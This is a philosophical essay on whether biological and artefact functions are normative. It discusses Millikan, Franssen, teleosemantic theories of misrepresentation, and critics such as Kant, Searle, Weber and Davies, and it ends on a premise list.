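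Some artefacts have long been reproduced but have never worked. People in many countries wear the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, to protect themselves from the evil eye. Assuming there is no evil eye, no nazar has ever done this. Preston calls the functions of such artefacts phantom functions. Artiga reports that Preston found these cases compelling but set them aside because she thought no theory could satisfy every demand. She later proposed a criterion that lets phantom functions count as proper functions. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* objects that this criterion cannot support the normative side of proper functions, and that it conflicts with her own account of how copies of a new prototype acquire their proper functions.

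An account based on the designer's intention handles both cases, since people can intend what they cannot achieve. The use-plan theory is only partly successful. It allows for capacities that a thing is only supposed to have, so a prototype can have a function if its designer had good grounds for expecting it to work. But in 2013 Ali Razeghi claimed to have invented a time machine, presumably without good grounds. Artiga observes that newspapers questioned whether the machine could work, but generally not what it was for. If a function requires a justified plan, the machine presumably had no function, and the newspapers were wrong to assume that it had one.

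### Functions that come from intentions

Millikan introduced derived proper functions partly to deal with prototypes. Her favourite example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before. The shade has no history of selection, but the mechanism that produced it was selected for matching the chameleon's skin to whatever lies beneath it. On this background, the mechanism's job is therefore to make the skin this shade of brown. The brown's function is to hide the chameleon, and it derives that function from the mechanism.

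Millikan argues that the capacity to form intentions evolved, and that an intention's proper function is to bring about whatever is intended. When Sundback builds a device to join two edges of cloth, the device derives that function from his intention. It keeps the function even if it doesn't work, because, as Millikan points out, a producer operating in conditions that are not normal for it may make something that can't do its job.

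An ordinary hammer has the function of driving nails both because people have reproduced hammers for that purpose and because its maker intended it for that purpose. Its owner may instead intend it to hold the door open. Millikan distinguishes a thing's function from what it functions as. A rock may function as a paperweight without that being its function. Derived functions also belong to things that an intention produces, and the owner did not produce the hammer. So the owner's intention seems to give a function to the act of putting the hammer by the door, but not to the hammer.

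Capraru objects that direct and derived functions are not the same kind of thing. We could say without contradiction that the chameleon's mechanism has the function of hiding it, and does this by producing patterns, but that the pattern itself has no function. If so, Millikan has two definitions under one name. We might unify them for the chameleon by saying that selection has favoured the match between skin and background, and that each new pattern is part of another such match. This won't work for a pen, which has nothing in particular to match when it is made, since a stranger may write with it decades later on another continent.

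The first objection shows at most that "proper function" covers two related notions. The pen may not need to match its surroundings, because it can match its maker's intentions as soon as it exists. Neither objection gives a reason to deny that the failed zipper has a function.

Artiga combines intentions with reproduction. He counts an effect as a paradigm case of an artefact's function if people have reproduced artefacts of that type partly because of the effect, and if some agent with control over the artefact designs it, makes it or intends to use it for that effect. A hammer's function of driving nails meets both conditions, whereas holding the door meets only the second and would be a marginal case at best. The failed zipper's function of joining cloth would also be marginal at best. That seems too weak, since joining cloth is the only thing the zipper was ever for. Millikan's theory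 handles the hammer and the zipper better.

But if Millikan is right, the maker's intention does not give the zipper a stronger kind of norm than a heart has. Millikan applies her notion of function to artefacts and organs alike, and it is not prescriptive in either case. What the inventor intended is a descriptive norm, and the faulty zipper falls short of it. If the zipper also *ought* to work in some stronger sense, that "ought" needs another source.

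### What a buyer may expect

An obvious place to look is among the people who make and use artefacts. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, starts from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's idea that a fact is normative when it says that some other facts make a difference to what someone should do, believe or desire. Franssen then analyses what we say about artefacts as follows, with a drill as the example:

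- "This is a good drill" means that the thing has certain features, and that because of them, anyone who wants to have a hole drilled has a reason to drill with it.
- "This is a malfunctioning drill" means that because of its features, people have a reason not to drill with it.
- "This is a drill" means that because of its features, including its design history, people have a reason to believe that they have a reason to drill with it if they want a hole.

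A burnt-out iron gives us a reason not to iron with it, but it can still serve as a paperweight, arguably better than a working iron, since nobody will need it for ironing. The reason need not be conclusive either. For example, a robber whose gun is jammed may do well enough by waving it around. Franssen adds that users must have the abilities and be in the circumstances that the plan of use presupposes, so a twelve-year-old has no reason to drive a car to school, however good the car is.

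On this account, "this kettle ought to heat water" is a category mistake if "ought" refers to what someone has most reason to do, because kettles do not act for reasons. Franssen proposes that the speaker instead means they are justified in expecting the kettle to heat water. They may have good evidence, such as the testing that went into the design, or they may have a right to the kettle's performance because a manufacturer, shop or repairer has promised it.

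The promise matters because most of us don't know how our kettles work. According to the abstract of *Knowledge of artefact functions*, we mostly learn what things are for from others. We also rely on designers to have done their work properly. The promise also explains why we speak differently about natural objects. In *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, De Ridder (2006) notes that we can say a physical object "ought to" behave in some way when we have good evidence that it will, but that we have no right to expect it to behave as we want.

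If a hammer's head flies off at the first nail, the owner can complain to the manufacturer, who sold it as a hammer. But if the owner uses it as a doorstop and it slides, letting the door slam on someone's fingers, there is nobody to complain to. Similarly, Franssen thinks we have only ourselves to blame if we sit on a cardboard box and it collapses. Artiga observes that many warranties reflect this distinction by covering only damage that occurs in proper use.

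These norms are as genuine as any. Makers ought to keep their promises, and a shop that knowingly sells a dud kettle wrongs its customer. But the shop has the obligation, not the kettle. The people behind an artefact may even want different things from it. Capraru suggests that a bridge can have one function for the authorities, who want to connect two regions, and another for a politician who wants to win votes. If the votes don't come, the politician is disappointed, but nobody would think the bridge needed repair.

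Promises and expectations do not account for every failure. Sundback had promised nobody a working zipper, and after enough failures he would hardly have been justified in expecting the next attempt to work. Yet each prototype that didn't work was still a failed zipper. Franssen agrees about such cases. Many early jet engines exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition, but he still counts them as jet engines because of their design.

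The idea that reasons explain malfunction faces a difficulty. Suppose you find a burnt-out kettle and a brick in a skip. You have equally good reason not to try to boil water in either, and nobody has promised you anything about them, but only the kettle is malfunctioning. Franssen says that the difference between a malfunctioning K and something that is not a K lies in its design history. Without that condition, a sugar cube would count as a malfunctioning aeroplane. But then a fact about the kettle's past makes it faulty, since the reason not to use it applies equally to the brick.

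### Good knives and good thumbscrews

A function might set a standard of goodness for things of a kind, rather than give anyone a reason. In Burelli's example, a knife that can't cut isn't a good knife, even if it is light, durable and beautiful. If a clumsy maker produces a knife that cuts nothing, it is still a knife, but a very bad one. The standard also applies regardless of how we use the thing. A microwave used to store socks still has the function of heating food, and we can still judge it as a microwave.

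This view easily explains why the kettle is a bad kettle but the brick is not a kettle. It also explains why the prototype is a bad zipper even if no one was entitled to expect a better one. Burelli concludes that functions provide standards of good and bad performance that do not depend on what an observer intends or says.

But we can't tell from the function "cutting" alone what counts as cutting well. Franssen thinks we call one knife better than another because we prefer the results, such as a smoother cut or less effort. Those preferences depend on the job. A sharp knife is good for most purposes but bad for opening the uncut pages of an old book. People who cut gypsum blocks for interior walls do best with a cheap or worn saw, because the blocks would ruin a good one. But as Franssen notes, somebody rich enough to buy a new saw every day would have no reason to prefer the worn one.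 Burelli could reply that these tools belong to narrower kinds with narrower functions, so a book-opening knife has its own standard. That seems right, but we distinguish the narrower kinds by what people want to do.

Burelli's view implies that a thumbscrew is a good one if it causes terrible pain, is easy to adjust and never jams. He discusses a similar case, the good assassin, who is good at killing and for that reason cannot be a good person. He thinks that morality takes priority in such conflicts and that there should be no assassins. We can say the same about thumbscrews without denying that some are better thumbscrews than others.

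On Franssen's analysis, a thumbscrew is good if people who wish to crush thumbs have a reason to use it. He distinguishes rational from moral grounds for action, so he can say that torturers have a rational reason to use it but ought not to act on that reason. The fact that we ought not to kill our neighbour, he writes, is "totally unrelated to the quality of the knife selected for the job".

Many people will think that a wish to torture is no reason at all to pick the better instrument. Franssen's text leaves room for this view. He introduces his analysis by saying that whether we have a reason to use a particular drill depends on whether we have a reason to use a drill in the first place, but his definition mentions only what a person *wishes* to achieve. This difference matters little for drills, but it matters for thumbscrews, because torturers wish to torture but may have no reason to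 use any thumbscrew. If they have none, a thumbscrew can be good although nobody has a reason to use it.

A maker's promise doesn't supply the norm either. A blacksmith may have promised a torturer a thumbscrew that works, but it is hard to believe that this gives the torturer a right to one. If the screw jams, the thumbscrew is faulty, and the torturer may be surprised because the blacksmith's work is usually reliable, but nobody ought to mend it.

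So goodness of a kind survives this test, but only in a weak sense. When we call the thumbscrew good, we say that it does what thumbscrews are for in the way that their users prefer. Someone who hates torture can agree, without approving of the thumbscrew, wanting it or recommending it. Burelli might insist that this is still an evaluation, and our use of the word "good" supports him. But the evaluation seems to be the torturers', and the rest of us only report how the thumbscrew does by their standard. Burelli's own remark about hearts supports this reading, since he says that we have reasons to fix a bad heart and adds that we care a lot about having a good one.

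### A kettle in an empty kitchen

The norms around artefacts are therefore real, but they come from people. A faulty kettle matters because somebody wants tea or has paid for a kettle that works. As the thumbscrew shows, an artefact can have a function and a fault without these norms.

Suppose everyone dies and a burnt-out kettle remains in an empty kitchen. Nobody is left to have a reason to avoid it, to expect anything of it, or to keep or break a promise. It is still true that somebody made it to boil water, that people kept making kettles because kettles boiled water, and that this one can't. We would still be right to call it broken, but we would only be comparing it with what its maker intended and what earlier kettles did.

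The kettle could not be faulty if there had never been any people, though its fault gives someone a reason only while people are alive. The encyclopedia illustrates Lynne Rudder Baker's view of artefacts with a cosmic ray that strikes a sheet of scrap metal and happens to turn it red with white lettering. The result may look exactly like a stop sign, but it isn't one, and it would not be a defective stop sign if the lettering came out wrong. Preston would agree that it has no proper function, since it is not a copy of anything.

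Even in the empty kitchen, the kettle still has a descriptive norm to meet, of the same sort that a history of selection sets for hearts. The maker's intention sets this norm but doesn't explain why the kettle ought to meet it, so artefacts are a harder case than they seemed. That "ought" comes from the promises people make about kettles and from what they want to do with them.

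## What do teleosemantic theories mean by calling functions normative?

People can have false beliefs even when nothing is wrong with their brains. Teleosemantic theories explain what a mental state represents by the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and they have to account for such errors. Their defenders try to do so with the same sort of function that hearts have. But if having a function only means having a descriptive norm to meet, it is unclear whether functions can explain why a false belief is a mistake.

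Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, distinguishes the representation (presumably a brain state) from its target, the paper, and from its content, *cat*. You have made a mistake because the target does not fit the content. A theory of content has to explain why your brain state has the content *cat*, and therefore why the paper doesn't fit it.

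The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Cats cause the state in question, but on this occasion crumpled paper caused it, so its content is *cat or crumpled paper* and you made no mistake. Nobody could mistake one thing for another on this theory, since anything that causes the state becomes part of what it represents. Following Jerry Fodor, philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory puts an "or" into the content where there should be none.

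Fred Dretske's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, begins with indicating. A state R indicates C if and only if C obtains and, given R and certain background conditions, the probability of C is one. So a state can't indicate something that isn't so, but it can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do it. If a fuel gauge sticks at "half full" while the tank is empty, it doesn't indicate the fuel level, but indicating the fuel level is still its function. Dretske suggested that representations are states with the function of indicating, and that this is why they can be wrong.

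### From a function to an error

Frogs catch flying insects by snapping at them, but they also snap at other small dark things that move past, such as a pellet that an experimenter flicks through the air. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general recipe for saying what the frog has got wrong. Suppose that a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and that the system's function is to achieve some end E. Let C be the condition that ensures that B leads to E. Then R represents C. For the frog, the steps are as follows:

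1. Earlier frogs snapped at insects and caught them, which helped those frogs to survive and breed. The frog's prey-catching system therefore has the function of catching flying insects.
2. A visual signal in the frog's brain makes it snap in a particular direction.
3. Snapping in that direction will catch a flying insect only if there is one there.
4. So the signal represents that there is a flying insect in that direction.
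5. A pellet now causes the signal, and the frog snaps. There is no insect there, so the signal is false.

The frog's eyes, brain and tongue may all be working properly. Its prey-catching system fails only because the circumstances are wrong, like a healthy sperm that never meets an egg. So the theory rightly allows for error without malfunction.

A signal may even be false most of the time. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of eagle calls. This could still be a good arrangement for the monkeys, since a needless glance upwards does very little harm and an unnoticed eagle can kill. But the call has only ever helped monkeys when there really was an eagle, so it means *eagle* even if it is nearly always false.

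Millikan's theory leads to a similar result through Normal conditions, the conditions under which earlier items succeeded. A beaver slaps its tail to signal danger, and the other beavers take cover. In the past this has helped them only when there was danger, so the slap represents danger. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on Millikan, point out that the beavers also needed oxygen to flee. But the slap doesn't represent oxygen, because the time and place of slaps vary with the time and place of danger, not with anything about oxygen.

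Whether the frog's signal represents an insect is less certain. Fodor objected that we could just as well say the frog's visual system is for responding to small, black, moving things. If so, the signal represents the pellet correctly, and the frog has made no mistake. Papineau answers that no frog ever benefited from catching a speck of dirt. But no frog benefited from catching an insect either unless the frog swallowed and digested it, so perhaps the signal represents something to fill the stomach, or a source of nutrients.

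To rule these out, Papineau borrows Neander's idea that a part has a function specific to it. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but if oxygen isn't circulating, the lungs may have failed rather than the heart. The heart's specific function is to pump. Similarly, if a frog catches an insect but can't swallow it, its prey-catching system still works. That system's specific function is to catch insects, so the signal that guides it represents insects.

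Neander drew a different conclusion, in part from research on toads, which catch their prey in much the same way. According to *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (Egan, 2022), certain cells in a toad's midbrain, the T5-2 cells, respond to things that move like worms, parallel to their longest axis, and make the toad turn towards them. Neander argues that these cells represent a moving worm-like stimulus, rather than prey or food, because they respond selectively to such stimuli. It seems to follow that a toad which turns towards a worm-shaped strip of cardboard represents it correctly, even though it gets no food. Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumes that unhelpful surroundings alone can't make a trait in a healthy animal malfunction.

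So two philosophers who agree about where functions come from can disagree about whether a frog has made a mistake. *The normativity problem* argues, more radically, that we can specify functions precisely enough to allow for error only by tacitly relying on human practices, especially our practice of citing people's beliefs and desires as reasons for what they do. Papineau's argument depends on which part of a hungry frog has failed to do what selection favoured it for, and Neander's on which features of a stimulus make the cells respond. Neither seems to require treating the frog as if it had reasons, though we may well be tempted to describe it that way. Their disagreement suggests instead that there may be no precise answer about what a frog represents.

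Egan doubts that we need selection. Scientists can find out what the toad's cells respond to without knowing their history, and on her view the standard of error comes from the mathematical function that a system computes. Suppose we interpret a device's physical states as numbers, and the device as adding them. If the states for 57 and 43 lead to the state for 99, the device has miscalculated. If damage puts it in a state that doesn't stand for any number, it has malfunctioned rather than miscalculated.

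This standard doesn't depend on history, but it is just as descriptive as Millikan's, since a wrong answer is merely one that differs from the sum. It also depends on our interpreting the device as adding, because someone could say instead that it correctly computes a strange function whose value for 57 and 43 is 99. Egan can reply that interpreting it as adding explains how the device usually succeeds at its task, whereas a teleosemanticist would say that the device is *for* adding.

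### A modest sense of "normative"

In her 1984 book, Millikan sometimes wrote that things are "supposed to" perform their proper functions. She later pointed out that she had defined "supposed to" naturalistically, in terms a natural scientist could accept, and had listed it in the book's glossary of technical terms. She also explained that she took "proper" from the Latin *proprius*, meaning "one's own", as in "property". A proper function in her sense is just a function that belongs to the thing itself, although in ordinary English we tend to be evaluating something when we say it is functioning properly.

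Even "ought" can be used without prescribing anything. Millikan's example is someone who looks at the western sky and says that it ought to be sunny tomorrow. She adds that she never intended proper functions to capture normativity in general. She meant them to explain only one kind of error, "unfulfilled purpose and its relatives", which includes false representation. Her definition of proper function doesn't depend on whether the word "purpose" is literal here.

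Neander and Peter Schulte take a similar position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these theories. They report that teleosemanticists who call functions normative usually mean only that a thing can malfunction. They say it is unclear whether this makes functions "genuinely" normative, because it is unclear what genuine normativity requires. But they are definite that these theorists place the norms of both functions and content on the "is" side of Hume's gap. The claim about content is bolder, because many people would agree that a heart's function prescribes nothing and still think that we ought not to believe what is false.

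Suppose a vervet monkey gives the eagle call because of a cloud. The call is false, but it doesn't follow that the monkey ought not to have given it. Monkeys that waited until they were certain would sooner or later lose a companion to an eagle, so if vervets ought to do anything, they probably ought to keep raising false alarms.

Papineau also discusses people who overrate their own social standing. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that these beliefs have the function of encouraging people to be enterprising, which they do because they are false. Like other beliefs, they also have the function of guiding people's actions so that they get what they want, and for this they need to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money will be disappointed if they are not in fact popular. The falsity that helps the belief serve its first function prevents it from serving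 the second, and facts about these functions do not settle whether the person ought to give the belief up.

According to the encyclopedia, teleosemanticists may all agree that saying something has a function doesn't imply an "ought" without further premises. It refers readers to Pierre Jacob for discussion, but Jacob writes as if an "ought" did follow. In *Is meaning intrinsically normative?* (2001), he says that biology, unlike physics and chemistry, is "loaded with norms", and that a heart that doesn't pump is failing to do what it ought to do.

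Jacob and the encyclopedia seem to disagree only about which standards deserve the word "ought", not about what anyone has reason to do. Jacob thinks that biological norms come from natural selection and contrasts them with ethical norms, which people can recognise and knowingly break. He compares biological norms with the norms for a simple adding device, which "ought" to produce the sum of two numbers although it isn't conscious and has no motives. Nothing in his argument implies that anyone has a reason to repair the device or the heart, and his "ought" seems to express the same standard as Millikan's "supposed to".

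### Does a mistake imply an "ought"?

This standard may still be too thin for human thought. *Teleological Functionalism* objects that knowing what served our ancestors is not enough to know what we are doing now, "let alone what one should be doing now". We can put the worry as an argument:

1. If functions explain content, they explain what makes a false belief incorrect.
2. If a belief is incorrect, its holder ought not to have it.
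3. No such "ought" follows from facts about functions.
4. So functions do not explain content.

The teleosemanticists Neander and Schulte describe accept that no "ought" follows from facts about functions, so they have to deny that an "ought" follows from a belief's being incorrect. Jacob accepts that beliefs ought to be true but holds that this "ought" comes from biological functions. The critics accept all three premises, at least for human thought.

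The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss also deny that incorrectness implies an "ought", though not to defend teleosemantics. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), discusses what they call the simple argument. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green. Paul Boghossian inferred that the word's meaning immediately implies normative truths about how we should use it. Opponents reply that we can also use "correct" non-normatively, to sort uses of the word into true ones and false ones. Similarly, we can sort keys into those that fit a lock and those that don't without implying that any key ought to fit.

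Glüer and Wikforss say the same about thoughts in *Against Content Normativity*. They grant that a thought's content is essentially connected to the conditions under which it is correct, but consider this connection "by itself normatively innocent". We usually have reasons to prefer true beliefs, because they help us get what we want. But forecasts of rain also give us reasons to take an umbrella if we want to stay dry, and this doesn't make the weather normative.

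Jacob objects that many of our thoughts don't depend on what we want. If you hear barking and automatically think that there is a dog outside, your thought isn't an intentional action, and your concept of a dog applies correctly only to dogs, even if you would prefer to have false beliefs. Jacob is right, but a plain classification, such as whether a key fits a lock, would be independent of our desires too.

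However, the comparison with keys leaves something out. If you believe that there is a cat in the street when there isn't, you have made a mistake, but if you merely imagine it, you haven't. The distinction between true and false doesn't explain this difference, because what you believe and what you imagine are false in the same way.

*Norms of Intentionality* illustrates this with a story. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and gets some of the streets wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan for rebuilding part of Eugene. By coincidence, the two drawings are identical down to the last molecule. Where they differ from the city, Joe's map is mistaken but José's plan isn't, because the plan shows how the city is to be rebuilt. The drawings differ in their purpose, and the paper compares beliefs to maps and desires to plans. It concludes that a belief's correctness is genuinely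 normative, because the standard applies to the belief and isn't just one the belief happens to meet.

Glüer and Wikforss assume that norms of content would have to guide our thinking. This leads to a regress if norms are what give thoughts their content, since we would already need thoughts with content to follow the norms. *Norms of Intentionality* denies that the norms have to guide us. A map doesn't follow any norm, and we can't object that "ought" implies "can", because a map can't do anything.

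But an "ought" that guides nobody is hard to tell apart from a descriptive norm. Joe's map is mistaken in the same way that a failed zipper is faulty: it falls short of what its maker intended. A map can be faulty even when nobody ought to fix it, just as a torturer's jammed thumbscrew can. Teleosemantics can treat beliefs in the same way. The mechanisms that produce beliefs have the function of producing states that match the world, whereas our capacity to imagine presumably does not. A false belief is a mistake because it is false and beliefs are supposed to be true, in Millikan's sense of "supposed to".

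### Mistakes we can blame people for

This may not cover some mistakes. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, starts from John Haugeland's example of an insect-eating bird that avoids yellow butterflies because it evolved where most of them are poisonous. One day it rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland thinks biology gives us no grounds for saying the bird mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, since the bird was working properly and did what normal birds do.

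Toribio disagrees, because yellow has served as a sign of poison for this bird's species, and this time the sign was wrong. She calls such cases mindless misrepresentation and accepts that teleosemantics can explain them. She thinks it can't explain cognitive error, for which we can hold someone responsible. Her example is a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learnt that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and then asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask the logician for reasons and find fault with them, and we can say that the logician, unlike the bird, should have done better.

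Toribio compares her distinction with one that courts make. Ngok Keir, a man in Sudan, heard a noise in a field, thought it was a marauding monkey and threw his spear, killing a woman who was cutting grain. His senses and reasoning were in order, monkeys did raid those fields, and the court found him not guilty. Toribio considers his mistake a human counterpart of the bird's.

But the case also suggests that blame and falsehood are separate matters. Another man might have heard a human voice in the field, ignored it and carelessly concluded that it was a monkey. His belief would have had the same content as Keir's and been false in the same way, but we would blame him, unlike Keir, because of how he formed it. A theory of content has to explain why both beliefs were false, and it can leave blame to a theory of responsibility. The logician's false belief would likewise have been blameless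 if it had come from a misprint in a normally reliable atlas.

Toribio takes another argument from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Saying "I'm sorry" can restore contact after a quarrel, and so can a loud explosion that makes both people forget about it, but only the words work because of what they mean. She argues that teleosemantics defines correctness by success in some practical task, whereas a belief about the size of St. Louis can be false even if nobody ever acts on it.

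Teleosemantics does allow that, on any one occasion, a true belief may lead to failure and a false one to success. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing it has dried up, and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but its belief was false, because beliefs of that kind have the function of guiding behaviour to where the water is. Identifying past successes that could give someone a belief about the relative size of two cities is much harder. The encyclopedia describes this as the weightiest objection to teleosemantics and acknowledges that no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how we think about democracy, quarks or even carburettors. This is a serious gap, but filling it would require an account of where such contents come from rather than a stronger kind of norm.

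Robert Brandom would say that it does require a stronger norm, because he thinks our claims have content only through our holding one another to them. Someone who says that St. Louis is larger than London commits to defending that claim and accepting what follows from it. *The normativity problem* likewise holds that human normative practices constitute content, and that evolution can only explain how creatures with such practices came to exist. On views like these, separating blame from falsehood doesn't help, because a creature that nobody could hold to account would have no thoughts that could be false.

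One point in favour of views like Brandom's is that teleosemantics can seem to attribute representations too readily. The philosopher Tyler Burge complains that it ascribes them even to plants and bacteria, where they explain nothing. Some teleosemanticists accept this result, while others, such as Schulte, propose stricter conditions that would exclude bacteria. But the fact that false beliefs are mistakes doesn't support Brandom's view over Millikan's, since both can account for it. Brandom needs the further premise that only a creature we can ask for reasons has thoughts with content. Anyone who thinks a frog can mistake a pellet for a fly will reject that premise.

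## Is function talk about organisms a metaphor taken from human design?

A frog can mistake a pellet for a fly only if some part of the frog is for catching flies. Some philosophers doubt that any part of an organism is really for anything. The frog evolved without a designer or a plan, so perhaps we talk about its tongue as if it were a tool, much as we call the sea angry. On this view, a heart isn't literally supposed to pump blood.

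The doubters deny different things. Some think that claims that organisms' parts have functions are false, and some think they are true only relative to what we value. Others accept that hearts have functions but deny that hearts are supposed to perform them. A reply to one of these views can easily fail to refute the others.

### Studying organisms as if someone had designed them

In his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant held that mechanical laws govern nature, but also that nobody can study living things without asking what their parts are for. Ruse, in *Darwin and Design*, quotes the passage in which Kant tries to reconcile these beliefs. For Kant, the concept of a natural purpose is "regulative", meaning that it guides our research, rather than "constitutive", which would mean that it tells us what organisms are like. On this view, we study an eye by a "remote analogy with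 our own causality in accordance with ends", as though somebody had made it for a reason.

This is a claim about how we have to think. Kant doesn't conclude that organisms have no purposes, and he doesn't think they are just like machines. Organisms can regenerate and reproduce, whereas a watch can't repair its own scratches or produce another watch. On Hannah Ginsborg's reading of Kant, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these abilities lead us to see a natural purposiveness in organisms that artefacts lack.

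Kant said only that we must think of organisms as if they were designed, partly because he thought humans would never explain them by natural laws. He called it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass. Ruse thinks Darwin gave the kind of explanation Kant had ruled out. Animals with variations that helped them to see survived and bred more often, so eyes arose without any guidance. If Ruse is right, this reason for the "as if" no longer holds. We could then conclude either that eyes really are for seeing and selection explains how this is possible, or that biologists no longer need to mention purposes.

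Ruse is known for calling design a metaphor, but he insists that Darwin explained final causes (what things are for) and did not deny them. In the *Origin of Species*, Darwin discussed the "final cause" of the cuckoo's habit of laying eggs in other birds' nests. A cuckoo lays only every two or three days, so if she used her own nest, the first eggs would have to go unincubated for a while, or she would have to look after eggs and young of different ages at once. But in *Teleología*, Ruse (2023) also holds that such explanations depend on the metaphor of design for their heuristic power, or ability to suggest what to look for.

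These claims are compatible if biologists use the metaphor to find explanations but the explanations themselves don't contain it. A biologist might wonder why a designer would have given the cuckoo this habit, and then look for an advantage that selection could have favoured. How we arrived at a statement doesn't settle whether it is literally true. Ruse does trace value to us. On the mechanical picture of nature in which he places Darwin, the heart has no value in itself, and we value it because of what it does. Millikan could accept all of this.

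### Does a purpose have to be somebody's?

Nissen's *Teleological Language In The Life Sciences* analyses talk of purposes in terms of intention. This works for people, but ants presumably have few intentions, if any. Allen and Bekoff's *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior* quotes his answer that purposive statements about "lower organisms" imply an intention outside the organism, although there is none. If so, these statements are false, not metaphorical. Someone who calls the sea angry knows that it has no feelings. But on Nissen's analysis, a biologist who says what an ant's behaviour is for wrongly implies that somebody meant the ant to behave that way.

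Nissen argues that only his analysis explains why purposive language is still controversial in biology. But the biologist Ernst Mayr listed several other reasons for suspicion, including that purposive explanations can seem to invoke a special life force or to let future events cause present ones. Either worry could keep the controversy going even if nobody implied an intention.

Allen and Bekoff reply that some claims about the functions of ants' behaviour are literally true, and that Nissen can't explain this. Nissen would deny that they are true, so this reply does little to settle the question. It helps more to ask what would make biologists withdraw a claim about function. Someone who thinks that zebras' stripes are for deterring flies would probably withdraw the claim on learning that flies have always bitten striped and plain zebras equally often. They wouldn't withdraw it on being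 told that nobody intended zebras to have stripes, because they already believe that. Unless most biologists are contradicting themselves, their claims about function don't mean what Nissen thinks they mean.

### If we valued death, would cancer have a function?

John Searle ties functions to minds for a different reason. In a 1995 passage that Weber quotes in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, Searle argues that when we discover a function, the only natural facts we discover are causal, and we add a value to them. We say the heart's function is to pump blood because we assume survival is good. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to make those noises, and noisier hearts would be better hearts. If we valued death above all, the function of cancer would be to hasten death.

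Searle thinks claims that something has a function can be literally true, but only relative to what we value, so a world in which nobody valued anything would contain causes but no functions.

Weber answers that an ordinary function ascription leaves something unsaid. If we spell it out, it relates four things:

*F*(*X*, *G*, *S*, φ): with respect to goal state *G* in system *S*, the function of *X* is to φ.

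Such a statement is true if and only if *S*'s having *G* depends on *X*'s φ-ing. A goal state can be the circulation of blood, survival or evolutionary fitness, and it need not be anybody's goal. If we don't specify one, even implicitly, the ascription is neither true nor false. Once we do, the truth of the ascription depends on the organism and not on us. With respect to survival, the function of a mammal's heart is to pump blood, because the mammal's survival depends on the pumping, and this would be so even if nobody wanted mammals to survive.

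We can test Weber's analysis on Searle's own examples. If people began to worship God with thumping noises, hearts would still have the function of pumping with respect to survival. On this analysis, they already have the function of beating with respect to noise, just as a tumour already has the function of growing with respect to the patient's death. A change in our values would affect which functions we mention, but not whether these statements are true. Weber accepts that there are therefore countless functions, of which only a few are worth knowing about.

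Having to supply the goal ourselves doesn't seem to make functions subjective. Whether the church is to the left of the town hall depends on where we stand, yet nobody concludes that the positions of buildings are subjective. Weber seems right that Searle has confused our reasons for caring about a fact with what makes it a fact.

But Weber's reply treats the heart's contribution to survival and the tumour's contribution to death alike. A surgeon who removes a tumour doesn't think it was supposed to kill the patient. Searle may still be right that when we say what hearts are supposed to do, we have survival in mind because we value it. Weber doesn't try to show otherwise. In a footnote, he says he sees no normativity in functions beyond the fact that a part may fail to do what it is disposed to do.

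The formula also has trouble with organs that have failed. Weber mentions dialysis patients, whose regulation of water and salts no longer depends on their kidneys. By the formula, their kidneys no longer have the function of regulating water and salts, although they still seem to have it. Weber acknowledges this problem but sets it aside.

The etiological theory can help with both difficulties. Weber points out that it fits his formula if *G* is the fitness of ancestors that led selection to favour the trait. A dialysis patient's kidneys then keep their function, because it depends on what earlier kidneys did. Killing people is not a function of tumours, because the deaths caused by earlier tumours don't explain why there are tumours today. Even if we chose to ask why a trait exists, the answer doesn't depend on our choice or on whether we favour survival.

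### Expectations about hearts

Paul Sheldon Davies argues that a history of selection can't supply a norm, or create expectations as people can. In a review of Davies's 2001 book *Norms of Nature*, published under the same title, Brandon explains that Davies accepts functions of Cummins's kind. Davies therefore agrees that a working heart literally has the function of pumping, and rejects only the idea that selection could make it *supposed* to pump. On his view, animals whose hearts pumped well simply left more descendants than others did, and it doesn't follow that the next heart should do anything.

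He appeals to habits of mind to explain why there appears to be a norm, much as Hume did to explain why we believe that causes necessitate their effects. Nearly every heart anyone has looked at pumped blood, and we partly understand what pumping does for the rest of the body, so we expect the next heart to pump too. We then mistake this expectation for a standard that exists in nature.

But our expectations often don't match our judgments about malfunction. A cardiologist may expect a diseased heart to stop pumping and still think something is wrong with it when it does. A summer without rain may astonish us, but we don't think the clouds are defective. Davies has an answer about the clouds, because he denies that the water cycle has the hierarchy of parts and wholes that functions require. Sperm are harder for him to explain, because they belong to such a hierarchy and have the function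 of fertilising eggs, even though nobody who knows how few succeed expects any given sperm to do so.

Even if this psychological claim is wrong, Davies can still ask what kind of norm a history of selection is meant to create. On the descriptive view, it creates a descriptive norm, so Millikan agrees with Davies if he only means that history can't place a heart under an obligation. Davies also argues that a heart that can't pump is not of the type that selection favoured. This would be a more serious objection to her view, but it fails if we can classify hearts by their ancestry.

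### The premise that carries the weight

Apart from Kant, these critics could all accept some version of the following argument:

1. A thing is literally supposed to do something only if some mind intends, values or expects its doing so.
2. No mind was involved in producing the parts of evolved organisms.
3. If people now want or expect those parts to do something, that is a fact about people and not about the parts.
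4. So nothing in an evolved organism is, in itself, literally supposed to do anything.
5. We still speak as though it were, so this way of speaking must come from our own purposes, values or expectations.

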